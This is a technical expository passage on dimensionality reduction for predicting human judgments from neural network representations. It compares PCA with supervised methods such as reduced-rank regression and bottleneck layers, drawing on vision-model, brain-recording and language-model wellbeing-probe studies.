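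A supervised count is informative when it could have come out much higher. Predicting 50 ratings could take up to 50 dimensions, one for each readout. If it takes only six, all 50 readouts can be built from the same six directions.

Similarity judgments also allow high counts, because the readout compares whole vectors. It predicts the similarity of items i and j as

$$\hat s_{ij}=x_i^\top M x_j$$

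where M is a table of weights for every pair of coordinates. The rank of M, which is the number of independent directions it uses, can be as high as the ambient dimension. Jha and colleagues limit it by passing both vectors through a narrow layer of k units, so that M has rank k at most. Even though each judgment is one number, a single dimension may be too few, as in the odd-one-out trial with the car, the dog and the van.

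These limits don't apply to PCA. Predicting a single rating can take any number of PCs, because the direction that predicts it may be a mixture of many of them. The PCA count then depends on how that direction lies relative to the directions of highest variance, while the supervised count is 1 regardless.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression is the standard supervised method when there are many outputs. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains it for neuroscientists, who use it to ask how many patterns of activity in one brain region help predict activity in another. The method has three steps.

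1. Fit an ordinary linear readout to all the outputs at once. This gives a matrix W with one column of weights per output.
2. Compute the readout's predictions for the training items, and run PCA on the predictions instead of on the representations.
3. Keep the top r components of the predictions, written as the columns of $V_r$, and restrict the weights to them:

$$W_r=WV_rV_r^\top$$

The r columns of $WV_r$ are directions in the original representation, and the restricted readout uses only positions along them. No other linear readout with r dimensions has a smaller squared error on the training data.

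Giving each of the 90-9-1 points two ratings shows the effect. Rating A is the point's position along the second PC, so its variance is 9. Rating B is twice the point's position along the third PC, so its variance is 2² × 1 = 4. Each method predicts the following share of the ratings' total variance.

| Dimensions kept | PCA | Reduced-rank regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 100% |
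| 3 | 100% | 100% |

PCA's first dimension is a direction that neither rating depends on. Reduced-rank regression starts with the second PC, which accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in the ratings. As Wu and Pillow explain, a direction contributes its variance multiplied by the square of its weight. Choosing the direction with the largest weight would be a mistake here, because the third PC has twice the weight of the second but accounts for only 4 units.

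With only two ratings, the count could not have exceeded 2. If there were 50 ratings, all of them mixtures of A and B, the count would still be 2, but it would be informative because the ratings could have depended on all three PCs.

The method also depends on the units of the outputs. If the researcher recorded rating B on a scale ten times as wide, its variance would rise to 400 and the third PC would come first. Researchers therefore need to put the outputs on a common scale beforehand if they care equally about all of them.

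Rank can overstate how many dimensions matter, because some may contribute much more than others. Wu and Pillow describe a model of rank 10 in which two dimensions account for 95% of the variance in the predictions. They suggest computing the participation ratio of the predictions, which is about 1.7 for ratings A and B.

Some researchers combine PCA with a supervised step. *H-Probes* (2026) first reduces a language model's representations with PCA, then learns a supervised projection, to five dimensions by default, that predicts distances within a hierarchy. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the predictions improved as PCA kept more principal components, up to 50. Five dimensions may be enough to compare distances, but the probe computes those five dimensions from 50 principal components.

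### Brain activity predicted from language models

Paris and Finn (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of reduction in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used language models' representations of the words people heard to predict those people's brain activity, not their choices or ratings. They had three datasets: recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, recordings from electrodes in three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and brain scans of eight people listening to stories.

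Paris and Finn took representations from five layers of each of six models: GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B, RoBERTa Large and a version of GPT-2 with random weights. For each layer, they ran reduced-rank regression and PCA on the training data, kept k dimensions, fitted a new readout and scored it on held-out recordings. The podcast data had 1,200 usable electrodes, so the number of dimensions needed with reduced-rank regression could have been in the hundreds.

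Supervised reduction needed tens of dimensions in all three datasets, with an average of 20 for the podcast. This is 1–3% of the representations' full dimension. PCA generally needed hundreds. The directions that best predict brain activity therefore differ from those along which the models' representations vary most.

The directions also worked for new people. Paris and Finn found them using all participants except one, then fitted only the final readout to the remaining person's recordings. For the podcast and the brain scans, this took about as many dimensions as when that person's data helped choose the directions, but for the film it took noticeably more.

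However, a count in the tens doesn't show that the brain represents language in tens of dimensions. Paris and Finn point out that the recordings may be too coarse to carry more signal, or that the models may lack some of what the brain represents. The counts were also low for the randomly initialised GPT-2, so low counts don't depend on what a model learned in training.

The supervised directions can also reflect information the models never received. Speech loudness was easier to recover from the supervised dimensions than from the same number of principal components, although the models saw only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that loudness correlates with certain features of the text, and that the reduction kept those features because they helped predict people's brain responses to sound.

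### The threshold and the baseline

*State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the threshold matters. It introduces Spectator, a model that forecasts brain scans of people watching television and films. Spectator compresses the last three minutes of a person's scan into a vector of 2,048 numbers, then updates the vector as the film continues. A linear readout turns the vector into predicted activity in 1,000 regions of the cortex.

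Wei and colleagues left Spectator unchanged and refitted the readout to the top k principal components of its vectors. They did this both to forecast the next minute of activity and to predict how a person's activity would differ between two viewings of the same film.

| Share of the full score | PCs needed for forecasts | PCs needed for differences between viewings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
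| 80% | 48 | 48 |
| 90% | 96 | 128 |

The reported result is about 100 of the 2,048 dimensions, but a threshold of 50% would have given 12. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so each extra percentage point near the top requires more dimensions than the one before. The test used PCA, and a supervised reduction might need fewer dimensions.

The number of dimensions needed is more meaningful than its percentage of the total, because the designers choose the total. When Wei and colleagues retrained Spectator with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the forecast score rose by only 0.1 percentage points, and with 1,024 it fell by 0.2. If about 100 dimensions were enough in each case, the percentage would range from about 2% to 10%.

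The size of the full score also matters. Spectator's forecasts account for 16.0% of the variance in brain activity, so 90% of the full score is 14.4%. The 96 PCs capture most of what this model can predict, but that is a small part of the variance in the scans.

When the behaviour is a choice between two options, guessing alone can meet a threshold set on raw accuracy. If the full vector predicts 60% of preference comparisons correctly, a threshold of 80% of that accuracy is 48%, which random guessing would reach without any dimensions because it is right 50% of the time. The scores in *State of Mind* avoid this problem because a forecast that always gives the average activity scores zero.

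Paris and Finn set a stricter threshold than most. For each number of dimensions k, they ranked the electrodes or scan locations by how well the readout predicted them, and recorded the scores at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. They took the number of dimensions needed to be the smallest k at which all five scores reached 99% of their own peaks. An average could hide that the locations hardest to predict needed more dimensions, and curves for single locations are too noisy to use.

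The test excluded percentiles whose peak correlation was 0.005 or less, because there was almost no correlation to recover. Without that rule, the number of dimensions needed rose by about 1,000 for some layers. The supervised count was lower than the PCA count at every threshold tested, and the gap grew as the threshold rose. The finding that the supervised method needs fewer dimensions than PCA is therefore more reliable than either count.

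The count also depends on whether the baseline is the full vector's score or the peak score. In Paris and Finn's data, a readout from a few supervised dimensions often predicted better than one from the full vector. Suppose the correlation is 0.20 with 8 dimensions, peaks at 0.22 with 16, and falls back to 0.20 with the full vector. Then 8 dimensions match the full vector, but reaching 99% of the peak takes nearly 16.

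### Regularisation and the choice of items

A readout from the full vector can do worse than one from a few dimensions because it has thousands of weights to fit. With too few training items, it fits accidents of the training set, which is called overfitting. Ridge regression reduces this by adding a penalty, α, on the squared weights. For uncorrelated directions, it multiplies the ordinary weight on a direction with variance λ by

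$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

The penalty shrinks weights most along directions with little variance. With α = 9 in the 90-9-1 example, a weight on the first PC keeps 91% of its size and a weight on the third keeps 10%. If the rating depends only on the third PC, R² for the full vector drops from 1 to 0.19. A researcher who used this as the baseline for a reduced readout would wrongly conclude that the full vector holds very little information about the rating. Cross-validation would select a much smaller penalty for data this clean, but it may well select a large one with thousands of coordinates and noisy ratings.

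Regularisation can also raise the count. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a monkey's brain from 111 neurons in another. Without a penalty, the predictions were best with 4 dimensions. A ridge penalty improved them at every number of dimensions, and they kept improving up to 7. The extra dimensions carried signal, but without the penalty, overfitting added more error than that signal removed. A low count can therefore mean that the researcher had too little data to find the other dimensions.

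The rank with the best score can also change a lot from one split of the data to another. Some neuroscientists therefore choose the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the best, which gives a more stable but usually lower count.

The order of the PCs depends on the items used to fit PCA. In the 90-9-1 example, if the researcher fitted PCA only to items with the same position along the first PC, that direction would have no variance. The third PC would then become the second, and the PCA count for a rating that depends on it would fall from 3 to 2.

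Paris and Finn tested this by fitting PCA to the words of one dataset and using the resulting directions on another. In all six pairings of datasets, PCs from the other dataset recovered the predictions less efficiently than PCs fitted to the dataset's own words. Supervised directions also lost efficiency, and their losses tended to be larger where PCA's were larger (correlation of 0.58 over 184 comparisons). Part of the loss therefore seems to come from differences between the texts, though the datasets also differed in how researchers recorded the brain activity.

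Fitting each kind of item separately can underestimate how many dimensions are needed. Wu and Pillow note that the number can be low within every experimental condition but high across all of them. If ratings of animals depend on one direction, ratings of furniture on another and ratings of vehicles on a third, predicting each set requires one dimension, but predicting all three sets requires three.

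### Random subspaces as a control

A low count could mean that the useful information lies along a few particular directions, or that the network repeats it so widely that almost any set of dimensions that size would be enough. To find out which, researchers replace the chosen dimensions with the same number of random ones.

Wei and colleagues did this for differences between viewings, where the full vector scored 5.5%. The top 32 PCs scored 4.0%, much better than the 1.5% for 32 random dimensions. Still, the random dimensions recovered 27% of the full vector's score with only 1.6% of the space.

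Random dimensions do so well partly because each one mixes in some of the high-variance components. In the 90-9-1 example, a direction with equal weight on all three PCs predicts 90% of the variance in position along the first PC but only 1% along the third. Random subspaces therefore share some of PCA's bias, and they can predict a behaviour badly just because it depends on a direction with little variance.

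In some models, it hardly matters which dimensions are kept. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened text embeddings by keeping the first d coordinates, d random coordinates or the top d principal components, and found similar general trends. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly deleting up to half the coordinates only slightly reduced performance on search and classification. If a reduced vector performs well in such a model, this shows that the information is redundant but doesn't identify any special directions.

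This comparison needs more than one random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept a few random directions of a language model's representation and measured how well the model still judged whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy sometimes matched the full model and sometimes fell far below it. Accuracy rose faster and more consistently when a supervised readout selected the directions.

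Researchers can also run the control in reverse, by removing directions that seem useless and comparing the effect with removing the same number of random directions. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) did this with models that match images to text. Removing the supposed noise directions left accuracy at classifying photographs unchanged. Removing random directions usually lowered it, sharply in one version of CLIP, but sometimes raised it slightly in one SigLIP2 model.

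## Image networks and human judgments of similarity and category

Jha and colleagues asked how many of an image network's dimensions a readout needs to predict people's judgments. They found that accuracy levels off at about 10 to 20 dimensions for similarity ratings and about 8 for category choices. For the ratings, they describe this as a reduction of at least two orders of magnitude from the network's 4,096 features. But because there were so few photographs, most of that reduction would have appeared whatever ratings people gave.

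### Reweighting all the features

The baseline comes from Peterson and colleagues, who ran their six sets of 120 photographs through four image classifiers. A version of VGG predicted people's ratings best. Without any fitting, the inner products of its vectors accounted for 58% of the variance in the ratings of animals, but only 19% for furniture. Peterson and colleagues then fitted a weight $w_k$ for each feature:

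$$\hat s_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{4096}w_k\,x_{ik}\,x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the activation of feature k for photograph i, and a ridge penalty keeps the weights small.

How much the weights helped depended on the test data. R² rose to 0.84 for animals and 0.67 for furniture when only pairs of photographs were held out, but reached only 0.74 and 0.35 when whole photographs were held out. Jha and colleagues use the figures from the stricter, whole-photograph test as their baseline. The weights were also specific to one kind of object. Weights fitted to animals gave an R² of 0.02 on furniture, far worse than using no weights.

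Reweighting also cannot combine features. Suppose people's ratings depend on the difference between two activations, so that the similarity of photographs i and j is $(x_{i1}-x_{i2})(x_{j1}-x_{j2})$. This expands to include terms such as $x_{i1}x_{j2}$, which pair one feature with the other. The reweighting formula has no such terms, so it can't reproduce these ratings even with all 4,096 features, while a readout from a single well-chosen direction can.

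A linear readout can do better than the reweighted vector. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020) found that stretching or shrinking each feature separately was too restrictive. With more general linear transformations, the readout correctly predicted 90.3% of people's two-way choices about bird photographs, up from 67.8%. Halving the rank of the representations from 4,096 to 2,048 did not reduce accuracy, but Jha and colleagues attempted a far larger reduction.

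### A narrow linear layer

Jha and colleagues call their narrow layer a bottleneck. If it has k units, its weights form a matrix W with k rows and 4,096 columns, and the predicted similarity is the inner product of its outputs for the two photographs:

$$\hat s_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$$

They scale each vector to length 1 and leave VGG-19 unchanged. Training adjusts only W, to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

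$$L=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j(\hat s_{ij}-s_{ij})^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is people's average rating. The layer is linear because the aim was to extract useful dimensions from the representation, not to compute new ones. Jha and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of photographs, with bottlenecks of 1 to 64 units, and scored it by six-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they reduced the vectors to between 1 and 64 principal components and reweighted those with Peterson and colleagues' method.

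The table gives R² for each readout. The last two columns show the scores for 64 dimensions divided by the score for all 4,096 reweighted features.

| Photographs | Raw vector | All features, reweighted | Bottleneck, 64 units | PCA, 64 PCs | Share kept by bottleneck | Share kept by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 86% | 64% |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 98% | 88% |
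| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 83% | 75% |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 94% | 80% |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 93% | 57% |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 88% | 94% |

Sixty-four dimensions reach the 95% threshold only for vehicles, although furniture comes close. The case for a smaller number depends on where the curves flatten. For animals, six dimensions give an R² of about 0.60, which is 94% of the score with 64 dimensions but 81% of the score with all features reweighted. For the "various" set, which mixes several kinds of object, six dimensions give 0.49, or 91% of the full score.

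Vehicles fit the pattern less well. Jha and colleagues chose 16 dimensions for that set by looking for the bend in the curve, but the R² there is 0.45, lower than the 0.51 for the raw vector, which involves no fitting. R² rises to 0.57 at 64 dimensions.

The bottleneck beats PCA on every set except vegetables. Some of this advantage may come from the readout rather than the directions. A 64-unit bottleneck has 262,144 weights and can combine features freely, while the PCA readout has one weight for each of its 64 components. Jha and colleagues don't report scores for random directions as a control.

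The scores differ between sets partly because people rated some sets more consistently than others. Peterson and colleagues put the reliability of the ratings at 0.90 for animals but 0.57 for fruits, so a much smaller share of the variation in the fruit ratings was consistent enough for a readout to predict.

### What the dimensions describe

The ratings alone don't determine a bottleneck's individual dimensions. Rotating the k-dimensional space leaves every inner product unchanged, so infinitely many sets of axes predict the ratings equally well. Jha and colleagues therefore used PCA on the bottleneck's output to pick one set of axes, then looked at how the photographs were arranged along them.

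For animals, the first axis runs from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separates birds from other animals. For the "various" set, the first runs from inanimate objects to dogs and people, and the third separates natural from artificial things. The same kinds of distinction appeared regardless of which photographs were held out. The first axis for vehicles was harder to interpret. It runs roughly from vehicles with two wheels or none to those with four, and accounts for only 12% of the variance in the bottleneck's output.

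Wider bottlenecks capture finer distinctions. With two dimensions, the animals fall into primates and everything else. With six, they form clusters of reptiles and amphibians, birds, primates, rodents, wild cats and grazing animals, much like the clusters in people's ratings. A count of six doesn't mean that people use six properties to compare animals, because six dimensions can represent more than six clusters, and distinctions that affect only a few pairs of photographs add little to R².

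The useful dimensions also differ between kinds of object. A bottleneck trained on one set predicted the others poorly. When Jha and colleagues trained one model on all six sets, accuracy again levelled off after a few dimensions. The model worked well for animals, vehicles and the "various" set, but vegetables, fruits and furniture needed their own dimensions. The pooled ratings contain no comparisons between objects from different sets.

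### The limit set by 120 photographs

Going from 4,096 dimensions to between 10 and 20 is a reduction of more than two orders of magnitude, but the number of photographs alone accounts for a factor of 34. Once centred, the vectors for 120 photographs span at most 119 dimensions, so 119 would be enough to describe them even if people compared photographs on thousands of independent properties. This part of the reduction is therefore not evidence about people or the network.

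Cross-validation lowers the limit further, since each round trains on only 100 photographs. Any part of a bottleneck direction outside the space spanned by those 100 vectors has no effect on the training predictions, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The model can therefore learn at most 100 useful directions.

Using 10 to 20 of the 119 available dimensions is a reduction by a factor of 6 to 12, and using six is a reduction by a factor of 20. This is about one order of magnitude, but it is still informative because the ratings could have needed 50 or 100 dimensions, and the curves flattened well before that. With so few photographs, though, there may be weaker dimensions that the readout cannot separate from noise, as happened with Wu and Pillow's monkey recordings.

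The starting figure of 4,096 is also high because many units in image networks have an activation of zero for most images, as Truong and Hasson (2022) found in *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces*. Removing most of these units did not worsen predictions of people's similarity judgments, and sometimes improved them.

Jha and colleagues tested whether the small sets explained their result by repeating the analysis with between 120 and 1,920 photographs per category from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Accuracy levelled off at between 10 and 20 dimensions throughout. If the number of photographs had been the main constraint, the number of dimensions should have risen as photographs were added.

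However, this control used no human ratings. Collecting ten ratings for every pair of 1,920 photographs would take 18.4 million judgments, compared with 71,400 for 120 photographs. The bottleneck instead predicted the cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling to length 1) between VGG-19's vectors. This tests whether a few directions can reproduce the network's similarities, but people's ratings of 1,920 animals might depend on distinctions that those similarities barely reflect.

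Predicting a network's own similarities also tends to give a low count. The best directions for reproducing inner products are those along which the vectors are largest, so this task is close to PCA. But each component's contribution to the inner products depends on the square of its eigenvalue. For the points with eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1, the first PC holds 90% of the variance but accounts for 99% of the variation in inner products:

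$$\frac{90^2}{90^2+9^2+1^2}=\frac{8{,}100}{8{,}182}\approx 0.99$$

This may help explain why the similarities needed only 10 to 20 dimensions even though the variance in VGG-19's vectors was spread over many more. The control makes it less likely that the low count for human ratings is due only to using 120 photographs, but it can't show what the count would be with more photographs.

### Hundreds of units, or a few directions

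Other researchers have reduced the same VGG-19 representations by keeping only some of the units, and their dimension counts are much higher. Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, used the same photographs and ratings. They removed one unit at a time, ranked the units by how much each removal worsened the prediction, then added them back in order and kept the set that best predicted the training ratings.

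This left an average of 557 to 830 of the 4,096 units, depending on the set. On held-out photographs, the remaining units predicted people's ratings better than the full vector for all six sets, with R² rising from 0.61 to 0.75 for animals. The remaining units' scores were also higher than those Jha and colleagues published for the bottleneck on every set except vehicles, but Tarigopula and colleagues did not rerun the bottleneck on their own test splits.

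The two results are compatible because one is a number of directions and the other is a number of units. A single direction can draw on all 4,096 units, so six directions may involve far more than six units. Conversely, the vectors of 800 retained units span no more than 119 dimensions across 120 photographs. The number of units also depends on the search method, since another procedure reached the same accuracy for animals with about 400 units instead of 800.

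*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), an earlier study, kept even fewer dimensions. It turned VGG-style features into on-or-off values and allowed only positive weights. For animals, fruits, furniture and vegetables, the fit gave nonzero weights to between 122 and 302 of the 4,096 features. Allowing only positive weights tends to set many of them to exactly zero, so part of this sparsity comes from the method.

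The full-vector baseline is also uncertain. When Tarigopula and colleagues reran Peterson and colleagues' reweighting on their own splits, it scored 0.25 for fruits instead of 0.36, which was below the raw vector's score. The bottleneck's published score of 0.30 is 83% of the original baseline but 120% of the rerun one. With only 120 photographs, the choice of split can determine whether 64 dimensions appear to lose information or improve on the full vector.

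They also tested whether the features that predict people's ratings are the ones the network uses to classify images. Reweighting the layer to fit people's ratings, without changing the final classification layer, reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 72.7% to 9.4%. Keeping only the selected units reduced it to 56–66%. The weights that best fit people's similarity judgments therefore work poorly for classification, even though they are applied to the same layer the network uses for that task.

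Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, compared the units that this procedure keeps for different kinds of object. Excluding the "various" set, it kept between 543 and 869 units for each category. The five selections together covered about 2,500 units, but only one unit appeared in all of them. The low counts for single categories therefore don't show that one small set of features predicts similarity in general.

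Different units can carry the same information, so Bavaresco and colleagues also ran 50,000 other photographs through the network and compared the first principal component of each selection of units. The correlation between scores was 0.90 for the fruit and vegetable units but only 0.14 for the fruit and vehicle units. Even within a category, the best units for predicting ratings of similar pairs differed from the best units for dissimilar pairs.

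### Category choices

For categorisation, Jha and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 choices in which people sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph received about 50 choices, which gives a distribution over the categories rather than a single label. The 512-dimensional representations came from ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into the same ten categories.

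A bottleneck reduces each vector to k numbers, and a model of human categorisation turns these into probabilities. In the simplest version, each category c has a prototype $\mu_c$, and the probability of choosing it falls with the distance d from the photograph to the prototype:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\gamma d(Wx,\mu_c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\gamma d(Wx,\mu_{c'})}}$$

In one version of the model, training adjusts the bottleneck weights W, the prototypes, and a parameter γ that controls how decisive the choices are. The other version uses stored examples instead of prototypes. In both, prediction accuracy levelled off at about eight dimensions, where it was close to that of similar models without a bottleneck.

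A linear classifier with ten categories never needs more than nine dimensions, even in a 512-dimensional representation, so needing eight is a reduction of only one. The network had also learned to separate the same categories people were choosing between, so its last layer should already arrange the photographs in a way that suits the task.

One of the controls supports this explanation. Jha and colleagues inserted an eight-unit bottleneck before ResNet-18's final layer and trained the whole network from scratch on the correct labels, not on human choices. They then gave the bottleneck's eight numbers to the categorisation models. The simpler prototype model had a prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) of 0.63, compared with 0.62 when the bottleneck had been trained on people's choices. The gap was larger for the model that stores examples, at 0.71 compared with 0.65. Most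 of what the eight dimensions capture about people's choices is therefore also what a network needs to name the objects correctly.

The same control tested how many dimensions the network needs for its own classifications. On CIFAR-10, an eight-unit bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, an eight-unit bottleneck reduced accuracy by about 1%, and a bottleneck of 32 or more units did not reduce it.

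CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different photographs, although Jha and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as the same photographs with finer labels. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists them as separate collections drawn from a larger one. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs in each of ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 600 in each of 100 other classes. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of finer labels, because the photographs and the amount of training data per class change along with the number of classes. It still shows that a network can separate 100 classes using eight numbers.

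Classifying more varied photographs took more dimensions. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 86.7% with the usual 512 dimensions and 81.1% with eight, and it levelled off only at 64. Using eight dimensions kept 94% of the full accuracy but raised the error rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, which is about 42% more errors.

In all these classification tests, the bottleneck was present during training, so the earlier layers could adapt to it. The tests show that a network can learn to classify through a narrow layer, but not that an ordinary network's 512-dimensional representation could be cut to eight dimensions after training with the same result.

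### Word vectors

As a last control, Jha and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck method would find a low number of dimensions in any representation. They applied it to Word2Vec and GloVe, two sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, to predict people's ratings in SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs. The word vectors needed more dimensions than the photographs did, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Accuracy rises all the way to 300 dimensions according to the text, but levels off at 50 to 100 according to the graph's caption.

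The method doesn't automatically return a number between 10 and 20. Jha and colleagues conclude that the low count is a property of image networks' representations. The comparison can't establish this, because the two tests differ in more than the type of model. Most photograph sets contain one kind of object, and every photograph appears in 119 pairs. SimLex-999 has only 999 word pairs, which cover a much wider range of meanings.

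Results for a narrower set of words suggest that the number of features needed depends on how varied the words are. Bavaresco and colleagues cite a study of similarity judgments about birds, in which about 20% of GloVe's features predicted the judgments better than the full vectors did, raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.37. For 300-dimensional vectors, 20% would be about 60 features.

### Newer vision models

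Much of the later work on human similarity judgments has used VGG-19, a network from 2014, or its close relatives. Bavaresco and colleagues still used VGG-19 in 2025. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) selected among the 512 feature maps in the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-16, a slightly smaller version. These studies extend the finding that part of a representation can predict people's judgments better than all of it, but they test it on the same kind of network.

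Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, tested a much wider range of networks, including CLIP and other models trained on images paired with text, and a very large image transformer. They mostly used odd-one-out choices, which can also be used to estimate dimensions directly from people's answers. Larger networks did not match people better, but the training data and training objective made a substantial difference. After a fitted linear transformation, the image-text models and the large transformer predicted 60–61.5% of choices, against a noise ceiling of about 67%. The transformation was a full square matrix, so it kept as many dimensions as the original representation and does not show how many were needed.

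*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) compared people's similarity ratings for 30 categories of rock with ratings from recent models such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and found strong agreement for most of the models. The study used eight dimensions for the human ratings and for every model so that it could align the results, and it took that number from an earlier analysis of the human data. Nobody seems to have repeated Jha and colleagues' count on a modern vision model with enough human-rated photographs for the count to be able to exceed 100.

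## Language models: wellbeing comparisons and multiple-choice answers

Jha and colleagues used people's ratings to choose which directions to keep, whereas a well-known test on language models used PCA to choose the directions and people's judgments only in the last step. Even so, a single principal component correctly predicted almost three times in four which of two events people find more pleasant.

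### One component against a fine-tuned model

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) took their scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. The part they used has about 23,000 pairs, 14,000 of them for training. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums. They tested 14 models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 embedding models and Microsoft's DeBERTa.

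They also tried seven prompts. One was the scenario alone. Two drew attention to its pleasantness, two began a comparison and left it unfinished (such as "is better than"), and two completed the comparison with the other scenario. For scenarios S and T, they then computed the input to the readout in two ways:

$$\varphi_{\text{single}}=P(H(f(S)))-P(H(f(T)))$$

$$\varphi_{\text{paired}}=P\big(H(f(S,T))-H(f(T,S))\big)$$

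Here f puts the scenarios into the prompt, H is the model's vector for that prompt, and P standardises the coordinates and keeps the top k principal components. If a prompt has room for only one scenario, f(S,T) is f(S). Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so a few very large coordinates cannot dominate the PCA. Single mode runs PCA on individual scenarios, while paired mode runs it on differences.

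The readout is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(S\text{ is more pleasant})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot\varphi)}}$$

With one component, the labels determine only which end of the component is the pleasant one and where the threshold lies.

The best one-component result was 73.7%, from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 in paired mode. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The best result in single mode was 68.4%. Accuracy levelled off at 10 to 50 components, and using more than 100 didn't help.

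When a linear readout produces a single score, as it does here, one supervised dimension will always match it. But PCA finds its first component without using labels, so that component's accuracy could have been close to 50%. The result therefore shows that one of the main ways the vectors differ across these scenarios is related to pleasantness.

This result is weaker evidence that one dimension is enough. The 2024 report by Freire and colleagues gives 73.9% as a leading one-component result and 81.84% as the best result with 300 components. One component therefore reaches 90% of the best accuracy, but only 75% of the improvement over guessing (23.9 of 31.8 percentage points). Matching BERT-large is also a modest standard, since the report cites 88% for GPT-4 with elaborate prompting. And 73.7% was the best of many combinations of model and prompt, where a prompt that helped one model could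 make another worse.

### Why differences can bring pleasantness to the front

Two scenarios about a toothbrush share a topic, and subtracting their vectors removes most of what they share. If a feature has variance v across scenarios and correlation ρ between the two members of a pair, the variance of its differences is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_S-x_T)=2v(1-\rho)$$

Suppose the three PCs with eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1 represent topic, pleasantness and length, and only topic is correlated within pairs.

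| Feature | Variance across scenarios | Correlation within pairs | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 90 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Pleasantness | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Length | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In PCA on the vectors for single scenarios, the first component is topic, and pleasantness accounts for 9% of the variance. In PCA on the differences between those same vectors, pleasantness is the first component and accounts for 62%.

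The use of differences came from research on whether models represent truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) attached opposite labels to the same text, subtracted the two vectors, and classified each text by the top principal component of the differences. This often separated true from false without labelled examples.

However, subtraction keeps everything that differs within a pair, including unwanted features, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out. If length had a variance of 20 in the example, the differences in length within pairs would have a variance of 40, and length would become the first component. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) found settings in which unsupervised methods of this kind picked up another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

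It is also unclear how much the subtraction helped with pleasantness. For prompts with one scenario, both modes apply a linear projection to the same vectors, so they differ only in the data used to fit the standardisation and PCA. The 2024 report dropped the two prompts that contained both scenarios. Paired mode then did only slightly better than single mode on average, and Freire and colleagues have low confidence in the advantage. The 73.9% came from single mode with the scenario alone as the prompt. Single mode used the same five prompts in 2023, when its best score was 68.4%, so the change of prompts doesn't explain the increase.

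If one component works nearly as well without subtraction, pleasantness must already be a leading source of variation among the single scenarios. This is probably partly because crowdworkers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness. The same component might rank much lower in a random sample of sentences.

### Why this is not the model's utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Freire and colleagues describe the direction they found as a reasonable utility function. A researcher could use it to rank scenarios, and it helps predict people's judgments. But the model, text-embedding-ada-002, has no preferences between scenarios for the direction to explain, because it only turns text into vectors and makes no choices.

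A model trained on human writing could learn to represent pleasantness even if it has no preferences of its own, because knowing whether an experience was pleasant helps predict what someone will write next. For example, people write different things after hurting their gums than after a pleasant surprise.

Even in a model that does make choices, the order of the principal components doesn't show which directions matter most to its behaviour. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* explains that one could stretch the representation along any direction and adjust the later layers to compensate. The network would behave exactly as before, but the stretched direction could become the first principal component.

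### More training data, more components

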